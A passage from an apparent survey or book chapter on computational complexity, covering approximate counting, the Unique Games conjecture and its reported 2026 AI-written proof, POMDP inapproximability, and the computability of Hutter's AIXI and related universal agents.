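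Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda found a fast way to estimate the number of perfect matchings in networks with two sides, such as workers and jobs. The general case took much longer to solve. *Diffuse Gaussian Truncation For Deterministic Approximate Counting* still listed it as open in September 2026. OpenAI published an AI-written solution on 6 October, and Liu and Meng (2026) simplified the proof later that month in *A simplified proof of the FPRAS for counting perfect matchings*. For any ε and δ, the algorithm returns an estimate within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count, with probability at least 1 − δ. Its running time is polynomial in the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

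The algorithm starts from a network whose number of possible rounds is known. If all 20 players were willing to play each other, there would be 19 × 17 × … × 3 × 1 = 654,729,075 possible rounds. The algorithm then gradually lowers the weight of the unwanted pairings. At each stage it samples rounds at random to estimate the factor by which the total weight has fallen, and it multiplies the starting count by these factors to get the final estimate.

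Sampling fairly is the difficult part, because a random walk that changes two pairs at a time can stay in one region for an exponentially long time. OpenAI's solution works with two matchings at once. The links on which they differ form closed loops that alternate between the two matchings, and the walk can also move by exchanging a whole loop.

Any estimate with a small relative error must distinguish a count of zero from a count of one. Edmonds' algorithm does this for perfect matchings. Doing it for the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable, so even a rough relative estimate of that count is NP-hard to compute.

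### Unique Games, 2002 to 2026

After Håstad's work, the best algorithms for several famous problems still fell short of the proven limits. One was Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If a coin toss decides each node's group, half the links run between the groups on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method.

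Their algorithm assigns each node an arrow of length one in a space of many dimensions, and turns the arrows so that linked nodes point in directions as nearly opposite as possible. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization technique, does this in polynomial time. A random plane through the origin then separates the arrows into two groups. If two linked arrows are at an angle θ, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, whereas the optimization counts the link as (1 − cos θ)/2. For every angle,

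$$\frac{\theta}{\pi} \;\ge\; 0.878\cdot\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2},$$

with the closest approach at about 134 degrees. The optimized total is never below the best cut, so the algorithm cuts at least 0.878 times as many links as the best cut on average.

Håstad's result on equations implied that guaranteeing a ratio above 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard. The proof uses a translation designed by Luca Trevisan and colleagues, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. If the best cut had 1,000 links, a fast algorithm could guarantee 878, and none could guarantee 942 unless P = NP. Nobody knew whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a value in between.

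In 2001, Subhash Khot, then a graduate student at Princeton, was trying to prove that a problem was hard to approximate. He realized that he could do it if another problem, called Unique Games, was hard (Quanta Magazine, *Subhash Khot, Playing Unique Games in Washington Square Park*, 2017).

In Unique Games, we colour the nodes of a network, and every link has a rule that matches each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. With 100 numbered colours, a rule might require the second node's number to be 7 higher than the first's, with 1 following 100. If some colouring satisfies every rule, we can easily find one by choosing a colour for one node and following the rules to all the others. If this leads to a conflict, we try another colour for the starting node, so a connected network needs at most 100 attempts.

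Lipton (2010), in *unique games a three act play*, points out that this method fails once a few rules can't be satisfied. If one rule in a hundred is misleading, a chain of 200 rules contains no misleading ones only about 13 per cent of the time. In 2002 Khot conjectured that no fast method can replace it. His conjecture states that for every ε > 0 there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from those where none satisfies more than ε. With the right number of colours, it would be hard even to tell networks where 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied from those where at most 1 per cent can. The PCP theorem had already led to hardness proofs for gaps this wide when the rules match many colours at one end with one colour at the other.

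Researchers then derived exact limits from the conjecture. Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that, if it is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 0.878 for Max-Cut. Khot and Oded Regev showed that it would also rule out a fast algorithm that improves on the factor of 2 for the museum's guards. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra proved that, if the conjecture is true, one semidefinite program gives the best ratio a fast algorithm can achieve for every constraint satisfaction problem. In these problems, the aim is to satisfy as many rules of some fixed type as possible.

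Many theorists doubted that a single method could be so powerful. Their doubts grew in 2010, when Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm for Unique Games that is much faster than exhaustive search, though it does not run in polynomial time. In 2014 O'Donnell asked colleagues at lunch whether they believed the conjecture, and only he and Khot raised their hands. Opinion shifted towards the conjecture in 2018, when Khot, Dor Minzer, Safra and others proved a version in which each rule allows two colours instead of one. Their result implies that, for Unique Games itself, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where half the rules can hold from those where almost none can.

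According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), Minzer heard a rumour on 11 September 2026 that OpenAI had a proof of the full conjecture. Minzer and two students had an unpublished result, and according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) they posted their 95-page manuscript three days later. In a revised version, *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), Fei, Minzer and Wang study networks whose rules match four colours at one end with one at the other. They prove that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where all the rules can hold from those where almost none can.

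This implies that in map-colouring problems, where linked nodes must have different colours, finding a valid colouring with a hundred colours, or any other fixed number, is NP-hard even if three are enough. Hardness had previously been shown only for up to five colours. Unique Games is less suited to proving the new result, because such proofs start from cases where every rule can hold at once, and those cases of Unique Games are easy.

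OpenAI published its proof on 6 October, with a Lean version. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) describes a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to Unique Games, with a fixed number of colours for each desired gap. The main new ingredient is a way to encode colours in longer strings. Random noise rarely changes the colour that a string represents, but any sufficiently large family of linear checks detects the noise with probability at least 1/8. According to Xie, the AI came to the conjecture as a step in answering a question about the limits of semidefinite programming.

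The proof doesn't contradict the fast algorithm of 2010, because the reduction produces enormous networks. If a formula with n variables became a network with n¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, an algorithm that took 2 to the power of N^0.01 steps on N nodes would need 2 to the power of n¹⁰ steps, which is far slower than trying every assignment to the original variables.

For Max-Cut, the best ratio is now settled unless P = NP. Under the same condition, if 99 per cent of the links can be cut, no fast algorithm can guarantee noticeably more than the 93.6 per cent or so that the Goemans–Williamson algorithm cuts on average. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found that OpenAI's release also proves the results for Max-Cut and all constraint satisfaction problems directly, without using Unique Games. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her describing the new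 encoding as "some alien craziness". Results that had assumed the conjecture now need only P ≠ NP. They include the exact limits for a quantum version of Max-Cut in *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026), which was two months old at the time.

A lattice is a regular, possibly slanted grid of points in n-dimensional space, and the closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given target. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to find a grid point within certain factors of the smallest distance, but those factors grew more slowly than any fixed power of n. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof of hardness for a factor that does grow as a power of n. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, highlighted that the proof doesn't rely on a conjecture like Unique Games.

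Some new encryption methods depend on related lattice problems, but the proof doesn't establish that they are secure. Their security requires the problem to be hard for larger approximation factors. Beyond a factor of about √n, the problem is probably not NP-hard, because both "yes" and "no" answers then have short proofs.

### Planning approximately with hidden states

In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed that an agent that can't see the full state of its world faces a similar barrier. For a POMDP with a finite number of steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best unless P = PSPACE. If the policy may depend only on the current observation or the time, not the whole history, the same holds unless P = NP.

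A gap is easy to create in planning problems because a world can repeat a test. In another version of the world with a hidden clause, the agent sets every variable of a 3-SAT formula with 800 clauses. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can always pass. If it isn't, every assignment makes at least one clause false, so the agent passes with probability at most 799/800.

These values are too close for a rough approximation to separate. But suppose the world runs 5,000 rounds, picks a new clause in each, and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent passes them all. With a satisfiable formula the best expected reward is still 1. Otherwise it is at most

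$$\left(\tfrac{799}{800}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.002.$$

An algorithm that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the best value could therefore solve 3-SAT. The proof doesn't need the PCP theorem, because the agent loses the whole reward if it fails even once during the run. Guaranteeing a fixed additive error is no easier, because we can multiply the reward by a million.

Discounting can avoid this result, because the number of steps that matter for a given precision doesn't depend on the size of the world. If the number of actions and observations is also fixed, then so is the number of histories, and the planning time is polynomial in the number of states. But even the 66-step example has far too many histories for this algorithm to be practical.

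### Two meanings of "inapproximable"

Every problem in this section so far has an algorithm that finds the best answer given enough time. The theorems rule out only fast algorithms, and nearly all the theorems assume P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE. There are other quantities that no algorithm can compute, however slow it is. Kolmogorov complexity is one, since any computable lower bound on it stays below some constant.

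Games between a referee and two players can be inapproximable in either sense. The referee asks each player a question, the players answer without communicating, and the referee decides whether they win. The game's value is the highest probability of winning. For ordinary players, a program can find the value exactly by trying every table of answers. But even distinguishing a value of 1 from a value near 0 is NP-hard.

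If the players can share entangled quantum particles, no algorithm can tell, for every game, whether they can win with near certainty or at most half the time. Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved this in 2020. A program that estimated every game's value to within 0.2 would give at least 0.8 if the value was 1 and at most 0.7 if it was 1/2 or less, so no such program exists. Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Computer Science Proof Cascades Through Physics and Math* (2020) explains the proof's connection to Turing's halting problem. *Approximating the Quantum Value of an LCS Game is RE-Hard* (2025), by Aviv Taller and Vidick, extends the result to games built from linear equations.

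The entangled value is still lower semicomputable. A program can search through ever larger quantum strategies, and the best winning probability found so far rises towards the true value. But the program can't guarantee that its estimate at any particular time is within 0.2 of that value. An objective can therefore be both limit-computable and inapproximable. When a source says an objective can be "approximated", it may mean either convergence or a guaranteed error bound, and a designer needs to know which.

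In planning, the best value of a POMDP with a finite number of steps is computable but hard to approximate quickly. Madani and colleagues showed that with unlimited steps and no discounting, no algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in every case. A faster computer helps with the finite version, at least on small inputs, but can't guarantee an approximation for the unlimited one.

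### Do minds approximate?

Cognitive scientists often model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference, in which the mind finds the most probable explanation of what it observes. Finding that explanation is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it, as Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij pointed out in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011). Researchers who give the common reply that the mind only approximates the calculation therefore still have to explain how a brain manages it. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij recommended looking for restrictions on the situations people face that make the inference tractable.

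Van Rooij and Wareham added in 2012 that an answer can have nearly the best value without resembling the best answer. Their example was a theory in which people accept some beliefs and reject others to satisfy as many constraints between them as possible. The same problem arises in Max-Cut on a ring of 1,000 nodes, where the best cut alternates between the two groups and cuts all 1,000 links. If we switch the group of every node in one half of the ring, we still cut 998 links, but 500 nodes are now in the wrong group. If the groups stand for accepted and rejected beliefs, this answer is no better than tossing coins at identifying which beliefs someone accepts.

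Gerd Gigerenzer and other researchers on heuristics reply that people use simple rules that work well in their environments, such as choosing the option that is better on the most informative cue, rather than trying to approximate an optimum. This avoids the objection because such rules need no guarantee for every possible input. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that the origin of well-adapted rules still has to be explained, and that finding a good set of rules for an environment is itself intractable in general.

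Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, judges a way of thinking by the quality of its decisions and the time it takes. Suppose one of two options has a 70 per cent chance of being better. An agent who calculates fully always chooses that option and is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent who imagines one possible state of the world, drawn with the correct probabilities, and acts on it is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If full calculation takes 25 per cent longer per decision, the agent who samples makes more correct decisions per hour. But drawing even one sample with the correct probabilities can be NP-hard, so this account also depends on situations having structure that makes the computation easier.

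Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij are right that the word "approximately" doesn't make an intractable theory tractable. The replies succeed by giving up the claim that people come close to the optimum in every situation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, takes this kind of argument too far. It argues that learning humanlike behaviour from data is intractable, even if the result need only be slightly better than chance. Michael Guerzhoy objected that the proof allows the data to follow almost any distribution, while human behaviour has structure that a learning system can exploit. This objection defeats the broad conclusion, because a worst-case theorem doesn't apply to a restricted class of inputs without a further proof.

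### Working without a general guarantee

When a theorem rules out a good ratio for all inputs, a designer can often restrict the inputs. Max-Cut has a fast exact algorithm for networks that can be drawn without crossing links. If no node has more than a fixed number of links, fast algorithms can achieve a ratio slightly above 0.878. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) uses a reduction from Unique Games to show how large this improvement can be.

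If the inputs can't be restricted, the designer can give up the advance guarantee and bound the error on each input instead. In the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, the optimized total for the arrows is an upper limit on the best cut. If that limit is 1,000 links and a heuristic finds a cut of 985, the cut is at least 98.5 per cent of the best. The theorem implies only that on some networks the proven figure will be much lower. In a POMDP, how well the agent would do if it could see the whole state is a similar upper limit, but it may be far too high when most of the task is finding out the state.

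The designer can also change the objective. Choosing where to put ten sensors so that they cover as many rooms as possible is NP-hard, but adding a sensor later never covers more new rooms than adding it earlier would have. Because of these diminishing returns, repeatedly choosing the position that adds the most new rooms covers at least 63 per cent as many rooms as the best arrangement. An objective that gives a reward only if every room is covered doesn't have diminishing returns. But a better ratio doesn't always mean a better result. Counting guards instead of free junctions gives the museum's algorithm a guarantee of using at most twice the minimum number of guards, but doesn't change where it places them.

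## 2000 to 2026: universal intelligence and the agent that would maximize it

Hutter described AIXI in 2000 and developed its theory in a 2005 book. According to *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter later derived their measure of universal intelligence, Υ, from the book's ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. Unsurprisingly, AIXI has the highest Υ. But scoring an agent by Υ and finding the agent with the highest score are different computing tasks, with different grades of difficulty.

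### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI combines Solomonoff's method of prediction with planning. In each cycle the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Solomonoff's M predicts a sequence that nobody can influence, so Hutter replaced it with a mixture of environments that respond to actions:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

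Here ν(e‖a) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including environments that may stop producing percepts. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible continuations of its history, assuming that it will also choose the best action at each later step. Distant rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

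Suppose AIXI's experience is consistent with only two environments, and one has a description two bits shorter than the other. AIXI gives the simpler environment probability 4/5 and the other 1/5. The left lever gives a reward of 0.5 in both. The right lever gives 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other. With five pulls remaining and no discounting, always pulling left gives a total of 2.5. Pulling right first reveals which environment is real, so AIXI can use the better lever from then on. The total is then 2 or 5, with an expected value of 2.6, so AIXI pulls right first. With three pulls remaining, pulling right first has an expected total of 1.4, compared with 1.5 for always pulling left, so AIXI pulls left.

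### Scoring a fixed agent

Legg and Hutter say Υ is uncomputable because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. That conclusion needs further argument, because uncomputable numbers can have a computable sum, as Ω and 1 − Ω add up to 1. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, calls Υ "only asymptotically computable", which doesn't specify whether the estimates rise, fall or do both. For a fixed computable agent, we can derive a more exact answer, and it depends on which environments the sum includes.

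Take AIXI's wide class of environments, with no negative rewards.

1. A program can list all the environments in this class.
2. K is upper semicomputable, so estimates of each weight 2^(−K(ν)) can only rise.
3. The agent's expected reward in ν is a sum over finite histories, in which each term is a reward multiplied by the probability of receiving it. We can approximate each probability from below, and no term is negative.
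4. Products and sums of such quantities also have rising estimates, so Υ is lower semicomputable.

Υ is not computable. One environment in the list pays a reward of 1 with probability Ω, whatever the agent does, and then pays nothing more. If its weight is w and all the other environments together contribute R, then

$$\Upsilon = w\,\Omega + R.$$

R is lower semicomputable by the same four steps. If Υ were computable, (Υ − R)/w would give falling estimates of Ω. Together with the rising estimates we already have, these estimates would make Ω computable, which it isn't.

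This classification follows from standard facts, but it is not a published theorem about Υ. The closest published result is in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which proves that an agent's value is lower semicomputable if rewards are non-negative and a program can approximate the probabilities of histories from below. This theorem covers the four steps above because an agent's Υ is its value in the universal mixture, as Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

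A tester can therefore confirm that an agent scores above 0.3 by finding enough environments in which it does well. Ranking two agents is harder because it also requires an upper bound on the weaker agent's score. The tester can calculate that bound only by giving the agent the maximum score wherever its performance is still unknown, and no computable procedure reduces this assumed credit to zero.

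### The narrower class of environments

The 2007 definition of Υ includes only computable environments that never stop producing percepts. Its sum must leave out every program that defines less than a full probability measure, and Wyeth and Hutter note that no algorithm can identify those programs. The derivation fails at step 1 because an environment may produce percepts for a billion cycles, add to the estimate of Υ, and then stop, after which the estimate has to come down.

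Whether a program defines a full measure is a Π₂ question, because for every history and every tolerance there must be a stage at which the estimated probabilities of the next percept add up to within that tolerance of 1. A halting oracle could find any program that fails, so we could start by including every program and remove each failure as the oracle found it. The estimates would then fall towards Υ, so the original Υ is no harder than Π₂, the level of the measure mixture. This doesn't show that Υ is that hard, since a better method might exist. Proving that it is would need a construction like the specially built machine for the measure mixture.

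A designer can thus make the score easier to compute by admitting more environments, as Levin did for prediction. If every reward is zero or negative, the estimates fall instead of rising. If some rewards are positive and others negative, Υ is the difference between two lower semicomputable numbers, so it is limit-computable, but its estimates may rise or fall.

Subtracting 1 from every reward can change which actions are best if the environment may end, but not if it never ends. An agent that receives only negative rewards does best if the environment stops, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on the suicidal behaviour that results.

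### No program computes AIXI

Over the wide class, the highest score any agent can achieve is also lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter approximate it by evaluating more and more policies in parallel and recording the best value found so far. This doesn't determine which action to take.

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI is uncomputable on every universal machine. If some program computed AIXI's actions, we could build an environment that runs the same program and gives no reward as long as the agent follows it. After the agent's first deviation, the environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle.

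This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight w in the mixture. AIXI learns to predict the rewards from its own behaviour, so after enough zero rewards it expects less than w from continuing to follow the program. It expects at least w from deviating, because the environment that rewards deviation is consistent with everything so far. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

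### When two actions are equally good

When the agent with the two levers has four pulls left, trying the right lever and staying with the left are both worth exactly 2. AIXI's real mixture contains infinitely many environments, so a program can only estimate such values, and its estimates may rise or fall as it keeps running. If one action is better, its estimate eventually stays ahead, but if the two are equal, the lead may keep changing forever, and a program that always picks the current leader may never settle on an action.

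Accepting a small loss helps here too. The program can keep its current choice until another action looks better by some fixed margin. Once the estimates are close enough to their limits, no action can gain that margin, so the choice settles. Using smaller margins at later steps keeps the total loss below any chosen ε. Leike and Hutter prove more generally that if the best values belong to level Δₙ of the arithmetical hierarchy, some exactly optimal policy belongs to Δₙ₊₁ and some ε-optimal policy to Δₙ. They add that ε may shrink over time at any computable rate, so the agent's value can converge to the optimum.

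They also show how hard an exact choice can be, even for an agent that knows its environment. The agent sees a number n and then chooses between α and β. Action β gives a reward of 1 in every later cycle. Action α gives the same reward if the nth program halts on a randomly chosen input i, which the agent cannot see, and otherwise gives none. So α is as good as β only if the nth program halts on every input. If the agent takes α in a tie, it must decide a Π₂ question each time it chooses.

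But this hardness comes from the rule for ties. An agent that always took β would also be optimal here and trivial to program. The theorem applies to optimal agents that break ties in a particular way, but a designer would usually be content with either action.

### Rewards in a world that ends

The other obstacle to computing AIXI was in Hutter's original definition of value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative. It takes the total reward up to cycle m, multiplies it by the probability of the whole history up to m, and lets m grow:

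$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k r_k$$

Here rₖ is the reward in cycle k and γₖ is its discount. If the environment ends after ten cycles, every history of eleven cycles has probability zero, so the rewards from the first ten are not counted. In effect, the agent considers only futures in which it survives forever.

An agent that uses the iterative definition can make bad choices. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The agent takes β and gives up 99 per cent of the available reward.

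The recursive definition counts each reward with the probability of reaching it:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:k}}\gamma_k r_k\,\xi(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$$

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a risky action yields a reward of 2, but each time it is taken, the environment has a 1/2 probability of ending before giving the reward. If the discount is 1/2 in the first cycle and halves in every later one, always taking this action has a value of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3. Under the iterative definition, the same policy has a value of 0, because the probability of surviving m cycles approaches zero as m grows.

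The recursive definition also lowers the value's level of uncomputability. Its sum can only rise as the horizon m grows, because later cycles only add rewards. The iterative value can fall whenever an environment ends, so computing it requires finding out which environments continue forever. The same difficulty prevents computing the measure mixture.

### Leike and Hutter's classification

The table gives Leike and Hutter's 2015 results. Each cell lists an upper bound, then a lower bound after the semicolon. "Π₂-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in Π₂. Δ₄ contains the problems that a program can solve with an oracle for Σ₃ questions. In the rows with a known environment, the agent is given the right ν and doesn't have to learn it.

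| Agent | Definition of value | Horizon | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Iterative | Infinite | Δ₄; Π₂-hard | Δ₃; Π₂-hard |
| AIXI | Iterative | Finite lifetime | Δ₃; Σ₁-hard | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard |
| AIXI | Recursive | Either | Δ₃; Σ₁-hard | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard |
| Known environment that may end | Iterative | Infinite | Δ₄; Σ₃-hard | Δ₃; Π₂-hard |
| Known environment that may end | Iterative | Finite lifetime | Δ₃; Π₂-hard | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard |
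| Known environment that may end | Recursive | Either | Δ₃; Π₂-hard | Δ₂; Σ₁-hard |
| Known environment that never ends | Either | Either | Δ₂ | Computable |

Under the recursive definition, an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable even with an infinite horizon. In a known environment that never ends, ε-optimal behaviour is computable if the discount function is, because the agent can ignore sufficiently distant rewards, as in a discounted POMDP. The upper bound for exact optimality is still one level higher than for ε-optimality, because ties can occur in a known environment too.

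### A gap between the bounds

The 2015 paper's abstract states that AIXI is not limit-computable, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the claim. The table supports it only for the iterative definition with an infinite horizon, and only on specially built machines. For the recursive definition, the lower bound is Σ₁-hardness, and some Σ₁-hard problems, such as the halting problem, are limit-computable. So the theorems leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit-computable or belongs one level higher.

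The later journal version, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017; published in *Theoretical Computer Science* in 2018), doesn't close the gap. It uses the recursive definition throughout and gives the same two bounds, but its abstract still says that AIXI is not limit-computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says more carefully that without the tolerance ε, AIXI "may be as hard as" Δ₃.

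The answer depends partly on how often AIXI faces a tie. If ties occurred in only finitely many histories, a program could store a choice for each and follow the leading action everywhere else, so its choice in every history would eventually stop changing. Leike and Hutter ask how often ties occur for the iterative version but leave the question open.

The lower bound for ε-optimal AIXI also depends on the machine. The proof uses a mixture in which, after a signal that encodes n, action α gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β gives a reward of 1 forever if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The values of α and β always differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must solve the halting problem. On an ordinary machine, the theorems show that exact AIXI is uncomputable but don't show the same for every ε-optimal version.

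### Must an ideal agent be limit-computable?

Leike and Hutter consider an ideal useless if ordinary computers can't approximate it, so they require it to be limit-computable. They regard ε-optimal recursive AIXI as meeting this requirement. But an agent has to act after a finite amount of computation, when the approximation may still be wrong.

Suppose a robot runs an anytime algorithm for ε-optimal AIXI and takes whatever action the algorithm recommends after an hour. The robot's policy is computable, so an environment can compute each of its actions in advance. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider an environment that gives a reward of 0 for the action such a policy takes and 1 for any other. The robot never receives any reward there, although it could have received 1 in every cycle. As with predictors, if the robot computes for longer before acting,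 a different environment of this kind defeats it.

Lattimore and Hutter note that their proof doesn't cover agents that use random numbers, but random choices help only a little. If an agent's program always finishes and chooses between two actions partly at random, an environment can compute the probability of each action to within 0.05 and reward the one that seems less likely. The agent's average reward is then at most 0.55 per cycle, out of a possible 1.

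An action may also be irreversible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, describes two environments in which the first action determines all future rewards. In one, α leads to a reward of 1 forever and β to 0 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. If the algorithm recommends the wrong action after an hour and the right one after two, a robot that acted after the first hour can no longer switch. A predictor that improves its estimate too late for one symbol can still use the improvement for the next.

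Limit-computability is therefore at least as weak a requirement for agents as for predictors. Calling ideals that fail it "useless" also seems too strong. Leike and Hutter mention impressive applications inspired by AIXI, and the one they cite dates from 2011, four years before they worked out how hard AIXI is to compute, so an ideal can evidently suggest a design before anyone knows whether programs can converge to it.

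### Agents that keep exploring

AIXI may also stop exploring too soon. If its prior gives too little weight to the true environment, it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Lattimore and Hutter proposed two definitions of eventually learning to do well. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero, and *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

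No agent meets the strong standard, at least with a computable discount function. Suppose that in one environment "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But a second environment may look identical until someone makes one of the long runs the agent has given up, and then give a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never discovers this, so it gets half the reward it could.

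Whether an agent can meet the weak standard depends on how far ahead it looks. If rewards lose a fixed fraction of their value with each step, some agents meet the standard, but none of them is computable. With a discount of 1/(k(k + 1)) in cycle k, the planning horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and no agent meets even the weak standard, because exploring thoroughly enough would require devoting a fixed share of its life to experiments. *Universal Intelligence* had presented a very similar discount as appealing because people also seem to plan about as far ahead as they have already lived.

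BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, when the planning horizon grows slowly enough. It estimates how much it could learn by exploring. If the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp explores for a full planning horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step as AIXI would. The best known upper bound for BayesExp is Δ₃, because it relies on exact optimization. Leike and Hutter replaced its exact choices with nearly optimal ones whose errors shrink over time, and proved that the resulting agent is limit-computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

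The standard has unpleasant consequences. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable state with no rewards counts as optimal from then on, since no action could do better. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless the environment already offers nearly maximal rewards, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable way of behaving, for any fixed length of time, infinitely often. This is because, for any given behaviour, some computable environment matches the real one until the agent has tried that behaviour often enough, and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that didn't try it often enough would miss those rewards.

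In a world with irreversible mistakes, "every way of behaving" includes disastrous ones. A designer can consider only environments where recovery is always possible. Suppose the harm from earlier mistakes fades over time and the discount function is well behaved. Leike's thesis proves that if an agent's expected gap to the best value then shrinks to zero, the average reward it loses per cycle also shrinks.

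### Reflective oracles

AIXI assumes that the real environment belongs to the class of environments it considers. This may be false if the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable and the class contains only environments that programs can approximate from below. Game theorists call a general version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. The problem is to find a large class of strategies in which each player can give positive probability to what the others actually do, even when all of them respond optimally to their beliefs.

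*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers whether a given randomized program outputs 1 with a probability above a given fraction, even if the program itself calls the oracle. A paradox seems unavoidable if a program calls the oracle to check whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no".

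The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the probability exactly equals the fraction. Let q be the probability that it answers "yes". The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would always answer "yes", making 1 − q zero. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer "no", making 1 − q one. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, and there the oracle may answer at random.

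The 2016 paper proves that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, so reflective oracles can't serve as general halting oracles. If a program could decide halting with any reflective oracle, it could do so with the limit-computable one, work out that oracle's answers in advance, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Reflective oracles aren't computable either. They give up some information by answering some queries at random, which makes them weaker than a halting oracle but still lets programs reason about each other.

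A version of AIXI whose environments can consult such an oracle can include other agents of its own kind in its environment class. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, this version also has a randomized anytime algorithm, a better computability result than any shown for exact AIXI.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) correct and extend the 2016 solution. The 2016 paper focused on unknown games and, by their account, did not fully formulate or prove an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the optimal responses to reasonable beliefs about that class. In a known game that repeats forever, players with such beliefs converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their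 own strategy.

If the players don't know the game, they can use Thompson sampling. Each player draws a possible environment according to its probability given the evidence so far, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues prove that these players also converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any computable game, and that their strategies can be limit-computable. But a player that stops approximating the oracle after an hour so that it can move is again an ordinary program, and an environment that can predict the probabilities of its moves can hold it to little more than half the available reward.

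## 2002 to 2026: universal induction and AIXI under a time limit

A designer who has to stop every computation after an hour can write that limit into the objective. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t steps. In the unlimited version, K(x), a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. With the limit, we can compute Kᵗ(x) by running every program up to about the length of x for t steps and taking the length of the shortest one that prints x. But for a string of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ programs to try. If each runs for 10,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ years.

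Time limits do the same to universal induction and to AIXI, which become computable but remain far too slow to use.

### Levin's search

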